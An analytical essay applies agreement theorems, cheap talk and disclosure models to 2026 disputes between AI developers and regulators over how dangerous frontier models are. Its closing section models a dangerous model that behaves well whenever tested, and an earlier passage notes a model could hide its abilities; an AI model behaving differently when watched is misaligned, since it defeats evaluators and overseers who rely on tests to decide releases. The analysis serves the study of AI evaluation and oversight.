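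The developer's l depends heavily on liability. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. Suppose the full harm is 19 but the developer would pay only 4. Its threshold is then 20%. If courts made the developer pay the full 19, the threshold would fall to 5%. California's demand for OpenAI's profits from the disputed practices is an attempt to raise l.

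Competition can produce the same gap even if a developer cares about the harm as much as a regulator does. Suppose the developer also puts the harm at 19, but thinks there is a 79% chance that a rival's model would cause it anyway. Holding back then avoids an expected loss of only about 4, and the threshold is 20% again. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, gave this kind of explanation for why companies keep building systems they fear. He cited commercial pressure and concern about "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

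Developers do face real rivals. Earlier in the year the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

But developers do not always act as if revenue decided everything. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk. A supporter of the stakes view can answer that Astra's risk was above OpenAI's threshold. The same answer could explain any decision a company makes, so unless someone measures the stakes independently, the stakes view has the same weakness that Aumann saw in different priors.

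For officials, b is small and l is large, because they get more blame for a dangerous release than credit for a safe one. This would explain a threshold of 5% or lower.

Politics could also raise or lower an official's threshold for acting against a particular company. After the Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic, some officials may have found it easier to act against Fable 5 than against another company's model. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers that same month. The choice of testers has become political too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have funded and staffed much of AI safety research.

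The evidence for rivalry between agencies is circumstantial. The National Security Agency, CAISI and the Commerce Department each have a different role in overseeing models, and each could gain influence by treating a model as the kind of problem it handles. The same division of labour would also make sense if each agency were simply doing what it is good at.

### Cheap talk

Stakes affect what people say as well as what they do. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different preferences. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, because an exact report would not be credible. It can reveal more when the two sides' preferences are closer.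 Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected errors in the proof, leaving the theorem intact.

In a simple version of the model, a danger score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the score, while the developer wants them 0.1 looser. If the regulator believed any exact score the developer reported, the developer would report 0.4 when the true score was 0.5. The developer can credibly convey at most whether the score is above or below 0.7.

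The regulator responds to "below" with a strictness of 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the averages of the two ranges. A developer with a score of exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, midway between them, so it does not care which message it sends. Developers with lower scores prefer to say "below", and those with higher scores prefer to say "above". If the developer wanted restrictions at least 0.25 looser than the regulator did, its messages would carry no information.

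The language of the Fable 5 dispute looks a little like this, since both sides used vague words such as "narrow" and "threat" and gave no probabilities. OpenAI had less reason to be vague with UK AISI in December, because UK AISI could not block a release.

However, different priors can also make two sides want different restrictions. A developer that shares the regulator's values but starts with a lower prior for the risk would want looser rules after the same test. It might also gather more evidence in the hope of changing the regulator's mind. Vague language is a sign that the two sides want different things, whether because of their stakes or their priors.

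Lying also usually carries a penalty, because someone may find out. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds this penalty to the model and finds that almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects exaggeration and corrects for it. A developer that truthfully said 14% would therefore lead the regulator to infer a higher number. Both sides may understand that published estimates run low, so a developer's stated 5% and a regulator's stated 20% could come from the same belief.

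### Selective disclosure

A developer can mislead without saying anything false by choosing which test results to publish, but in the simplest theory this doesn't work. The developer with the best result publishes it, so listeners expect something worse from anyone who stays silent. That gives the developer with the next best result a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst result stays silent.

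*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines two classic reasons why a sender may stay silent. Publishing may be costly because of verification, the risk of a lawsuit or what competitors could learn, or the sender may have nothing to publish and be unable to prove it. The paper treats both as a disclosure cost that only the sender knows and that is infinite for a sender without evidence.

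Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, publishing is free, and there is a 25% chance that a developer never ran the test. Developers who score below 1/3 then stay silent. Half of the silent developers never ran the test and would average 0.5, while the other half average 1/6, so the regulator expects a score of 1/3 from a silent developer. Publishing therefore helps only developers who scored above 1/3, since those who scored lower do better by hiding among developers who never ran the test.

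Outsiders have few ways to know which tests a company has run. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally and also funded some of the outside evaluators.

Bertomeu and colleagues show, however, that full disclosure can survive a moderate cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because listeners would place a very low value on anyone who stayed silent. A regulator that takes catastrophe seriously may therefore get a developer to disclose more than a less worried regulator would.

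A developer may also stay silent because of how its rivals, rather than the regulator, would react. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can patch their systems, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

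In an invented example that fits Ding's model, 60% of the laboratories holding such evidence are advanced, but advanced laboratories make up only 50% of those that publish a warning. The rival speeds up after half of the warnings. Doubling what a laboratory gains from reporting would double the number of warnings, but the rival would speed up after every one.

Warnings can be strategic too. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding treats the remark as a sign of how a competitor may read a warning, but concedes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. So a developer's public statements may not always understate the danger it believes in.

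### How companies respond to outside findings

If companies acted only on their beliefs about danger, one might expect them to respond to serious findings by outside testers. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that they do so. Its four authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the authors' preset criteria for significant risk.

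For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the authors found no "specific and proportionate" public response. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding.

This definition counts a fix as no response if it was private or did not credit the tester. Companies have reasons to fix things quietly, because publicly admitting that outsiders found a serious hazard could help a plaintiff and might show attackers where to look. The 86% is therefore a good measure of how little the public can verify, and an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding.

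Even if the true figure were close to 86%, it would not show whether stakes or beliefs were the reason. A company may ignore a finding because a fix would cost too much, or because it believes the finding is weak evidence of real danger. A better test would compare equally severe findings. If companies usually fixed the ones that were cheap to fix and left the expensive ones, stakes would be the better explanation.

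Anthropic's response to Amazon's report gives some support to this view. Anthropic built a new classifier for a finding it still considered minor while the government was keeping its model off the market, so the company's stakes had changed far more than its stated belief.

The Belfer Center study also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action. Regulators cautious enough to have thresholds of 5% should have acted more often. However, many of the public bodies involved had no power to take binding action, so their inaction is weak evidence of what their thresholds are.

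### What employees believe

Employees sometimes describe a gap between what their companies say and what their leaders think. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports the opposite suspicion, that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them.

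Coxon's account is the most direct evidence that stated beliefs differ from actual ones, but it comes from one person, who names no executive. Hubinger's figure is public, so it can hardly be a hidden belief. It also covers a decade of AI development across the whole industry, and someone could accept it and still think Fable 5 was safe to sell.

The fear of less responsible competitors reconciles Hubinger's position with the threshold formula. Without that fear, the formula implies that anyone who went ahead with a project that had a 10% chance of killing everyone would have to value that loss at less than nine times the gain from success, which few people would accept. But people who expect others to build the technology anyway may think that their own restraint would reduce the risk very little.

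Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that some feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

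These sources were not a random sample, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The models in question were also still unreleased, so the companies had so far done what the worried employees wanted on that point. The report is therefore better evidence of distrust over future decisions than of executives acting against their beliefs.

### Claims that other people can check

In June, Anthropic argued about the threshold, but it also disputed what Amazon's report showed, citing what other models could do. If the two sides differed only in their stakes, Anthropic could have accepted the officials' view of the danger and argued that the benefits were worth it. Amazon and the government had the report and could run the same tests, so a false claim would have been easy to expose at a time when Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell its product.

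In Kartik's model, claims get closer to the truth as lying does more harm to the speaker. Strategic distortion should therefore be weakest on the kind of point that Anthropic chose to contest. It is much more likely that the company believed what it said about the other models than that it was bluffing.

The stakes view has a good answer, which is that each side chose the true statements that suited it. Anthropic talked about what the researchers had obtained with the technique, while officials talked about what the model could do without its safeguards, and these claims did not contradict each other. The officials' claims were also harder to check because they spoke anonymously and published no test results, so they risked little by overstating the threat.

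Selective emphasis explains their private disagreement less well. In their direct talks on 12 June, each side could have raised the facts the other had left out, but they still failed to agree. Perhaps they were bargaining and saw no advantage in conceding anything, or perhaps each really thought the report meant something different.

Stakes may also change what people believe. Tsakas discusses motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because they want them to be true, and notes that researchers easily confuse these beliefs with the effect of stakes on choices. If commercial pressure has made a developer optimistic in this way, the stakes explain the source of the disagreement, but the two sides still have different beliefs. Paying them to act differently would not by itself make them agree on the facts.

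People with similar stakes also disagree about the facts. Some of the insiders whose views Mills describes think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others doubt it and want companies to stop training new ones. Many of them work for the same two companies and have similar reasons to want those companies to succeed, so different stakes probably don't explain why they disagree about whether the problem can be solved.

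## Whether both sides hold the same evidence and know it

A developer and a regulator may disagree about the facts because one of them knows something the other does not. Different priors are needed to explain their dispute only if both sides have the same evidence. Aumann's theorem separately requires that the two sides' posteriors be common knowledge. Both conditions were hard to meet in 2026, when the US government told its main civilian testers to stop publishing and OpenAI left out risk ratings that its own policy describes.

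### Results that the US government kept to itself

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing while the June executive order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The tests continued, so the government kept its evidence while outside experts lost access to it. The public learned from Anthropic that CAISI had judged Fable 5's safeguards to be strong, a finding Anthropic had an obvious interest in sharing.

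The order can also keep results from the company that built the model. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers. In the earlier example, the regulator could infer a flag from the developer's 47.1% because it knew how the developer's test worked. A company that does not know how often a classified benchmark flags safe models cannot do the same, so it could hear an official's sincere estimate and still have little idea what evidence lay behind it.

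CAISI made an exception in July for a Chinese model. Together with UK AISI, it released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes results from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models that the assessment did not name. That average could come from two models with almost equal scores, or from one at about 95% and another at about 57%. Readers therefore could not tell how capable any particular American model was, and they had no reason to treat the published result as typical of the unpublished ones.

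*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the voluntary testing framework the White House completed in August covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Outsiders lack both the rules of the tests and the results. Without the rules, they could not work out a likelihood ratio for a failure even if an official announced that a model had failed.

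By November, some also doubted that CAISI's findings would reach other officials unaltered. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. The article gives no example of an altered finding. But the suspicion alone makes a published figure less informative, because a reader who sees a low estimate has to ask whether the testers found little or someone softened the findings.

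### British testers and American models

UK AISI had less access to some new models than its American counterpart. On 9 September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model. The reports indicated that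 both companies would comply, but neither answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

If British and American officials had disagreed about Opus 5.5 that week, they would have relied on different evidence. UK AISI could test the public version like any other customer, but it would have needed the developer's help to test the model without safeguards. The gap closed for some models, and by December the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards off.

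### The risk ratings missing from OpenAI's reports

Developers also hold information that governments and the public lack. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish and follow safety policies. OpenAI had published its policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. Under it, the company gives each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

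Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The Midas Project answers that this framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

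California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in concerns that risk, so the missing rating matters more than the other three. OpenAI may have rated the risk without publishing the rating, or it may never have rated the risk in this form. If it never did, it may not have had a settled posterior for anyone else to learn.

### What a full report leaves out

Publishing every report would still not give both sides the same evidence. Testers cannot fully write down what they know about how hard they tried to draw out a capability and how close they came, and this knowledge matters most when they do not find the capability.

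Suppose that thorough testers find a dangerous capability in 80% of dangerous models, hurried testers find it in 20%, and neither ever finds it in a safe model. Both sides start with a 10% prior that a model is dangerous and read the same report, in which the developer's testers found nothing. The developer knows its testers were thorough, so its probability falls to 2.2%. An official who thinks they were as likely to be hurried as thorough ends up at 5.3%, more than twice the developer's figure.

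Writing "we tried hard" in the report would add little, because hurried testers would write it too. Hours of work are easier to check, and Anthropic cited thousands of hours when it defended Fable 5's safeguards. But an hour of testing by someone who has broken many models is better evidence than an hour by a beginner, and a log of failed prompts does not show which ones the tester thought had nearly worked. Officials would learn more about the testers' skill and these near-successes by working alongside them than by reading their reports.

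Government results have the same weakness. NIST calls the Kimi K3 assessment preliminary, and readers cannot tell how much higher the score of 32.2% would have been after another month of work. CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. If CAISI reports that it found nothing, a developer might reasonably wonder how long it was able to look.

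### Knowing that the other side disagrees

Aumann's theorem holds even when people have private evidence of all these kinds, including tacit knowledge, as long as their posteriors are common knowledge. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) has an example in which two people with a common prior disagree and both know it, but their disagreement is not common knowledge. The same is true in the following invented case.

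| State | Model | Prior probability | Regulator's probability of danger | Developer's probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true state) | Dangerous | 4/31 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Safe | 2/31 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Safe | 8/31 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Dangerous | 1/31 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | Dangerous | 16/31 | 2/3 | 1 |

The regulator cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 5. The developer cannot tell state 1 from state 3, or state 2 from state 4. In state 1, the regulator knows the developer's figure is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 in state 2 as well. The developer likewise knows the regulator's figure is 2/3. But the regulator does not know that the developer knows the regulator's figure, because in state 2 the developer could not rule out state 4, where the regulator would be certain.

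Now suppose that both sides read out their figures in the same room. Each already knew the other's figure, but the announcements publicly rule out states 4 and 5. In a second round, a regulator in state 3 or a developer in state 2 would therefore say zero. When both instead repeat their old figures, only state 1 remains, and both become certain that the model is dangerous. Two sides that already know each other's views may therefore still learn a lot by stating them openly.

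### When the figures are almost common knowledge

Perfect common knowledge is rare outside a room like this, so Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced it with a weaker condition. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end, as Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, explain. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people with a common prior have posteriors that are common p-belief, those posteriors cannot differ by more than 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the limit:

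|developer's posterior − regulator's posterior| ≤ 1 − p

Neeman's proof resembles the proof of Aumann's theorem. For each side, it collects the states in which that side is at least p confident that the situation holds. A side's posterior is the same throughout its own collection, so it equals the share of that collection in which the model is dangerous. At least a fraction p of each collection, measured by the shared prior, also lies in the other. If the model is dangerous in a share m of this overlap, each posterior must lie between pm and pm + (1 − p), so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. Neeman gives a three-state example in which they differ by exactly this much. When p is 90%, one person is certain of an event and the other gives it a 90% probability.

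The limit can be used to calculate how unsure two sides with a common prior would have to be about each other's beliefs to differ by a given amount. After one flag, the developer went from 2% to 14.0% and the regulator from 20% to 66.7%. If two sides with a common prior held those final probabilities, the probabilities could not be common p-belief for any p above 47%. People who have discussed a model for weeks and stated their probabilities would rarely be so unsure of each other's beliefs.

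Smaller gaps are much easier to explain. Figures of 5% and 20% are compatible with a common prior for any p up to 85%. For a rare catastrophe, one side could say 0.1% and the other 1% even with p at 99%, so a slight doubt about what the other side believes is enough to allow a tenfold difference.

The condition for approximate agreement can be even weaker. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996) shows that it is enough that the figures would be common p-belief if the parties ignored some of their information.

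None of these results applies directly to parties that never state an exact probability. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves a version for ranges. If it is common knowledge which range each party's posterior lies in, the two ranges must overlap. So if everyone understood a company's "low risk" to mean below 10% and an official's "serious threat" to mean above 20%, the company and the official could not both share a prior and meet the theorem's other conditions.

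Their theorem also allows for imperfect common knowledge, using two measures of error. The parties may misjudge whether they are in the situation under discussion by at most a share δ of its probability, and their posteriors may fall outside their ranges in at most a share ε of it. The gap between the ranges can then be at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). If both errors are 5%, the maximum gap is about 14 percentage points, so "below 10%" and "above 20%" would again be possible under a common prior.

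### Four assumptions behind the theorem

Even perfect common knowledge of the posteriors is not enough by itself. Lederman identifies four further things that Aumann's proof takes to be common knowledge:

1. which prior the parties share;
2. that each updates that prior by Bayes' rule;
3. that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
4. that nobody updates on anything false.

Weakening any one of these assumptions allows people with a common prior to disagree openly. In most of Lederman's examples, the parties share a prior, reason correctly and have only true beliefs, but they lack common knowledge that they do.

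In one example, someone rolls a die and two people, Evens and Odds, estimate the probability that the number is even. Evens learns only whether the number is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, so she always says 1/2. Odds learns only whether it is low (1–3) or high (4–6). If it is low, he has the same prior as Evens, that the die is fair, and says 1/3. If it is high, his prior makes 5 four times as likely as any other number, and he also says 1/3. When the number is low, the two share a prior but openly disagree, because Odds would have said 1/3 either way. In another example, it is even common knowledge that the parties share a prior, but not which prior they share, and their estimates stay at 2/3 and 1/2.

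The second assumption seems especially relevant to AI. In Lederman's example, Diotima reasons correctly and says 1/2. But her colleague Arnheim cannot rule out some other states in which she would have misjudged the evidence and said 1/2 when the right answer for her was 1/4. He therefore learns nothing from her figure and stays at 1/3. A developer that expects officials to sound alarmed whatever they find will learn just as little from their alarm. Officials who consider a company "overly confident", as one described Anthropic, will learn little from its reassurance, even though both sides may be reasoning well on this occasion.

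The third assumption can fail when evidence is hard to read. Clarisse sees a rectangle from a distance and cannot distinguish sizes less than 0.6 centimetres apart, so she does not always know exactly what she knows. Whichever rectangle is there, she gives one claim about its size a probability of 1/2, while Walter, who has not seen it, gives it 5/8. The fourth assumption fails whenever one party thinks the other might be certain of something false, even if neither is actually mistaken. Lederman considers this perhaps the most intuitive case.

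Lederman concedes that some of the examples feel artificial, but they still refute the argument that two rational parties who openly disagree must have different priors. The examples do not explain a disagreement between parties who have pooled all their evidence and reason correctly.

### The same word with two meanings

Parties who have pooled their evidence may still give different answers because they understand the question differently. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) proves that people with a common prior can agree to disagree if they interpret the same statement differently. Suppose a developer and a regulator both think there is a 30% chance that a model will give attackers some useful help, and a 3% chance that it will help them shut down a power grid. When asked for the probability that the model is dangerous, the regulator says 30% because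 it takes "dangerous" to mean the first event, while the developer says 3% because it takes the word to mean the second.

This is compatible with Aaronson's argument that people with a common prior would already agree on how likely each reading of an ambiguous sentence is, because Aaronson assumes that the parties consider every reading. In one of the cases that Halpern and Kets study, nobody realizes that another reading exists, so each takes the other's answer at face value. The disagreement should disappear once someone asks what the word means.

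Some speakers may prefer that nobody asks what they mean. Halpern and Kets mention a politician who knows that different groups of voters will interpret a remark differently and that none of them will notice the other interpretations. A company that calls a release "safe" could benefit in the same way.

An observer who records only what each side asserts may find it hard to tell ambiguity from different priors. Halpern and Kets show how to convert any model with ambiguity and a common prior into one with different priors and no ambiguity, in which the same statements are true. The reverse conversion is not always possible. Different priors can therefore describe every dispute that ambiguity can, and more, so Halpern and Kets think different priors may be too permissive as an account of differences in interpretation.

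### Which disputes need different priors

In California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, the state and OpenAI could start from the same prior, reason correctly and still disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI has records that the state is still trying to obtain. The Midas Project's complaint can also be explained without different priors. The Midas Project treats the Frontier Governance Framework as a commitment to rate every model, while OpenAI describes it as an explanation of how its existing practices fit the law. The two sides may well disagree about the danger too, but the complaint would be the same even if they agreed.

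Secrecy about test results reduces the need to explain these disagreements by different priors, but it does not show that any of these parties share a prior. As long as they hold different evidence, different priors could also be adding to their disagreement without anyone being able to detect it.

The Fable 5 dispute comes closest to requiring different priors as an explanation. When the Commerce Department sent its directive, the two sides' evidence differed enough that private information could explain their disagreement. The joint review then removed much of that difference, but Anthropic still held to its reading of Amazon's report. If the officials also held to theirs, and each side was 90% sure of the other's probability in the sense of common p-belief, a common prior would allow a gap of at most 10 percentage points. A larger gap would point to different priors, ambiguity about what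 counted as dangerous, or a failure of one of Lederman's four assumptions. Neither side has published the probability it held when the review ended.

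## Whether more testing brings the two sides together

If a developer and a regulator have pooled their evidence about a model and still disagree, they can run more tests and review the results together. Parties with different priors often reach nearly the same posterior as shared evidence accumulates, which statisticians call the merging of opinions. How well this would work for frontier AI depends on what the tests measure.

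### Why shared data usually produces agreement

Savage's theory of personal probability lets priors differ, but he held that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as informative evidence keeps arriving. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962. If two parties give zero probability to exactly the same events and watch the same series of data, their predictions about the rest of the series will converge (summarised in Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016, *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*).

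More testing can bring the two sides together quickly. Suppose the developer puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 2%, the regulator puts it at 20%, and they agree about the test's error rates. They run the test ten times. If the model is dangerous and they get the expected eight flags, both probabilities rise above 99.99%. If the model is safe and they get one flag, both fall below 0.001%. The regulator's odds are still 12.25 times the developer's, but hardly any decision would depend on the difference.

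On this account, different priors matter when a new kind of model appears, but their effect fades as test results come in, and a government can speed this up by paying for more tests.

However, a party can never learn something to which it gives zero probability. If a developer completely rules out that its model is hiding its abilities, no test result will change its mind. The theorem also covers only predictions about data. A developer and a regulator may both expect the next thousand tests to find no problems and still disagree about what the model will do after release.

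### When the two sides are unsure about the test

Acemoglu and colleagues study two people who see the same endless series of results but are uncertain how reliable they are. In AI terms, a model is either dangerous or safe, and each test run gives either a flag or a clean result.

In the standard version of this problem, both sides know the test's error rates. Suppose they are certain that it flags dangerous models 75% of the time and safe ones 25% of the time. If they are right, the flag rate eventually settles at 75% or 25%, and both learn whether the model is dangerous. But if the rate settles at 60%, which both had considered impossible, they attribute the difference to chance and never question their view of the test, however many results contradict it. Both become certain that the model is dangerous, because 60% is closer to 75% than to 25%.

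Acemoglu and colleagues find this unappealing, and give the example of inspectors searching a country for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like conclusive evidence of a programme, but if the inspectors found residue everywhere, they would start to doubt their instruments.

The paper therefore lets each side consider every flag rate possible, though some rates are much more likely than others. Let f(r | dangerous) be the probability density that a party gives to a long-run flag rate of r if the model is dangerous, and f(r | safe) the density if it is safe. After endless tests with a flag rate of r,

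final odds of danger = prior odds × f(r | dangerous) / f(r | safe).

This is Bayes' rule with a single likelihood ratio, because the endless series of tests counts as one observation, the flag rate. The ratio is finite, so the prior still affects the conclusion. Two parties may also use different densities for the flag rate, and so draw different conclusions from it.

Tiny doubts about the test can cause sizeable disagreements. In an invented example based on the paper's, the developer is 99% sure that the test is right 75% of the time, give or take half a percentage point. The regulator is 99% sure that it is right 76.5% of the time, with the same margin. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the flag rate is unrelated to danger and could be anything.

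| Long-run flag rate | Developer's final probability of danger (prior 2%) | Regulator's final probability of danger (prior 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.5% | 20% |
| 76.5% | 2% | 99.96% |
| 60% | 2% | 20% |

With a flag rate of 75%, the developer, who began more optimistic, becomes almost certain that the model is dangerous. The regulator concludes that the test is uninformative and keeps its initial view of the risk. If the two know each other's views of the test, they can foresee this kind of outcome. Each is nearly certain that only it will learn the truth.

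The paper's main theorem generalises the example. For any version of the problem in which both sides are certain about the test, some way of adding vanishingly small doubts leaves each side almost sure that they will disagree substantially and permanently. This holds even if their best guesses about the test's accuracy become identical as the doubts shrink, and even if they start with the same probability of danger.

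The theorem shows only that some small doubts have this effect. If both sides have exactly the same beliefs about the test, their final disagreement disappears as their doubts shrink. The sharp cutoffs in the example are also artificial, since a developer who expected a rate of 75% would hardly dismiss 76.5% as meaningless.

### Thin and fat tails

For smoother beliefs, whether the disagreement lasts depends on how much probability each side gives to the test's accuracy being far from that side's best guess (the tails of its beliefs). Acemoglu and colleagues derive this result under a technical condition on how those beliefs behave as doubts shrink.

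Suppose the developer's best guess is that the test is right 75% of the time, while the regulator's best guess is 85%. If the long-run flag rate is 85%, the regulator becomes practically certain that the model is dangerous. The developer also counts this rate as evidence of danger, because the rate is 10 points from the 75% the developer expected of a dangerous model and 60 points from the 25% it expected of a safe one. How strong that evidence is depends on the tails of the developer's probability distribution for the test's accuracy.

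If the developer's doubts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the likelihood ratio is about 40 million. The ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks, so the two sides end up agreeing. Any distribution with exponential tails, which fall off as fast as a normal distribution's or nearly as fast, gives the same result.

With polynomial tails, the density falls only as a power of the distance. If it falls as the inverse square of the distance, then because 60 points is six times as far as 10, the likelihood ratio is 6², or 36. It stays at 36 however small the developer's doubts become. A developer with a prior of 2% therefore ends at 42%, while the regulator is practically certain of the danger.

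Polynomial tails arise naturally when people don't know how much uncertainty they should have. For example, a normal distribution with an unknown variance becomes a t-distribution, which has polynomial tails. This seems to describe tests of frontier models, since testers have few past cases where they later learned whether a model was dangerous, so they can hardly know how wrong their interpretation of a test might be.

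The gap also depends on how far apart the two sides' best guesses about accuracy are. If the developer had expected 84% accuracy instead of 75%, the developer would have ended at 99%. Two sides that state their assumptions before a test can discover such a difference while they may still be able to reduce it.

Real testing is finite, and the paper's findings for limited data are more encouraging. It proves that if doubts about the test are small enough, the two sides' beliefs move close together and stay close for a long time before they diverge. The first few test results give only a rough estimate of the flag rate, which both sides interpret in much the same way. Their different views of the test start to matter once they know the rate precisely.

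In the paper's illustration, two people start with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and know the test's accuracy to about one part in a thousand. Their expected disagreement falls at first, begins to grow rapidly after about 30 observations and eventually approaches 56 percentage points, up from 33 at the start. UK AISI gave each Astra model only 12 runs at its hardest network, and tests that small could well bring opinions closer. Automated tests of a model's behaviour can run for thousands of conversations, enough for the later divergence to matter.

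### A dangerous model that passes every test

A simpler problem arises if some dangerous models never misbehave while anyone is testing them. Let q be the probability that a dangerous model behaves well whenever it is tested, and suppose that safe models always pass. Endless testing will eventually expose every dangerous model except those that always behave well. After endless clean results,

final odds of danger = prior odds × q.

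Suppose the regulator and the developer both start with a 20% prior that a model is dangerous, but the regulator thinks q is 30% and the developer thinks it is 1%. Suppose also that each test has a 10% chance of exposing a dangerous model that sometimes misbehaves under test. Each side's probability of danger then falls as follows.

| Clean results in a row | Regulator (q = 30%) | Developer (q = 1%) |
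|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 0.38% |
| Endless | 7.0% | 0.25% |

The first fifty tests reassure both sides, but after that the regulator learns almost nothing from more clean results. Both sides started with the same odds of danger, and the regulator's are now 30 times the developer's. If each would release a model only when the probability of danger was below 5%, the developer would release this one and the regulator would hold it back, however many more tests it passed.

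The two sides gave the same initial probability of danger, but their priors already differed about how a dangerous model behaves under test. No clean result can correct either side's value of q, because a safe model and a dangerous model that always behaves well produce the same test results. A single failure would raise both sides' probability of danger to 100%, because safe models never fail in this example.

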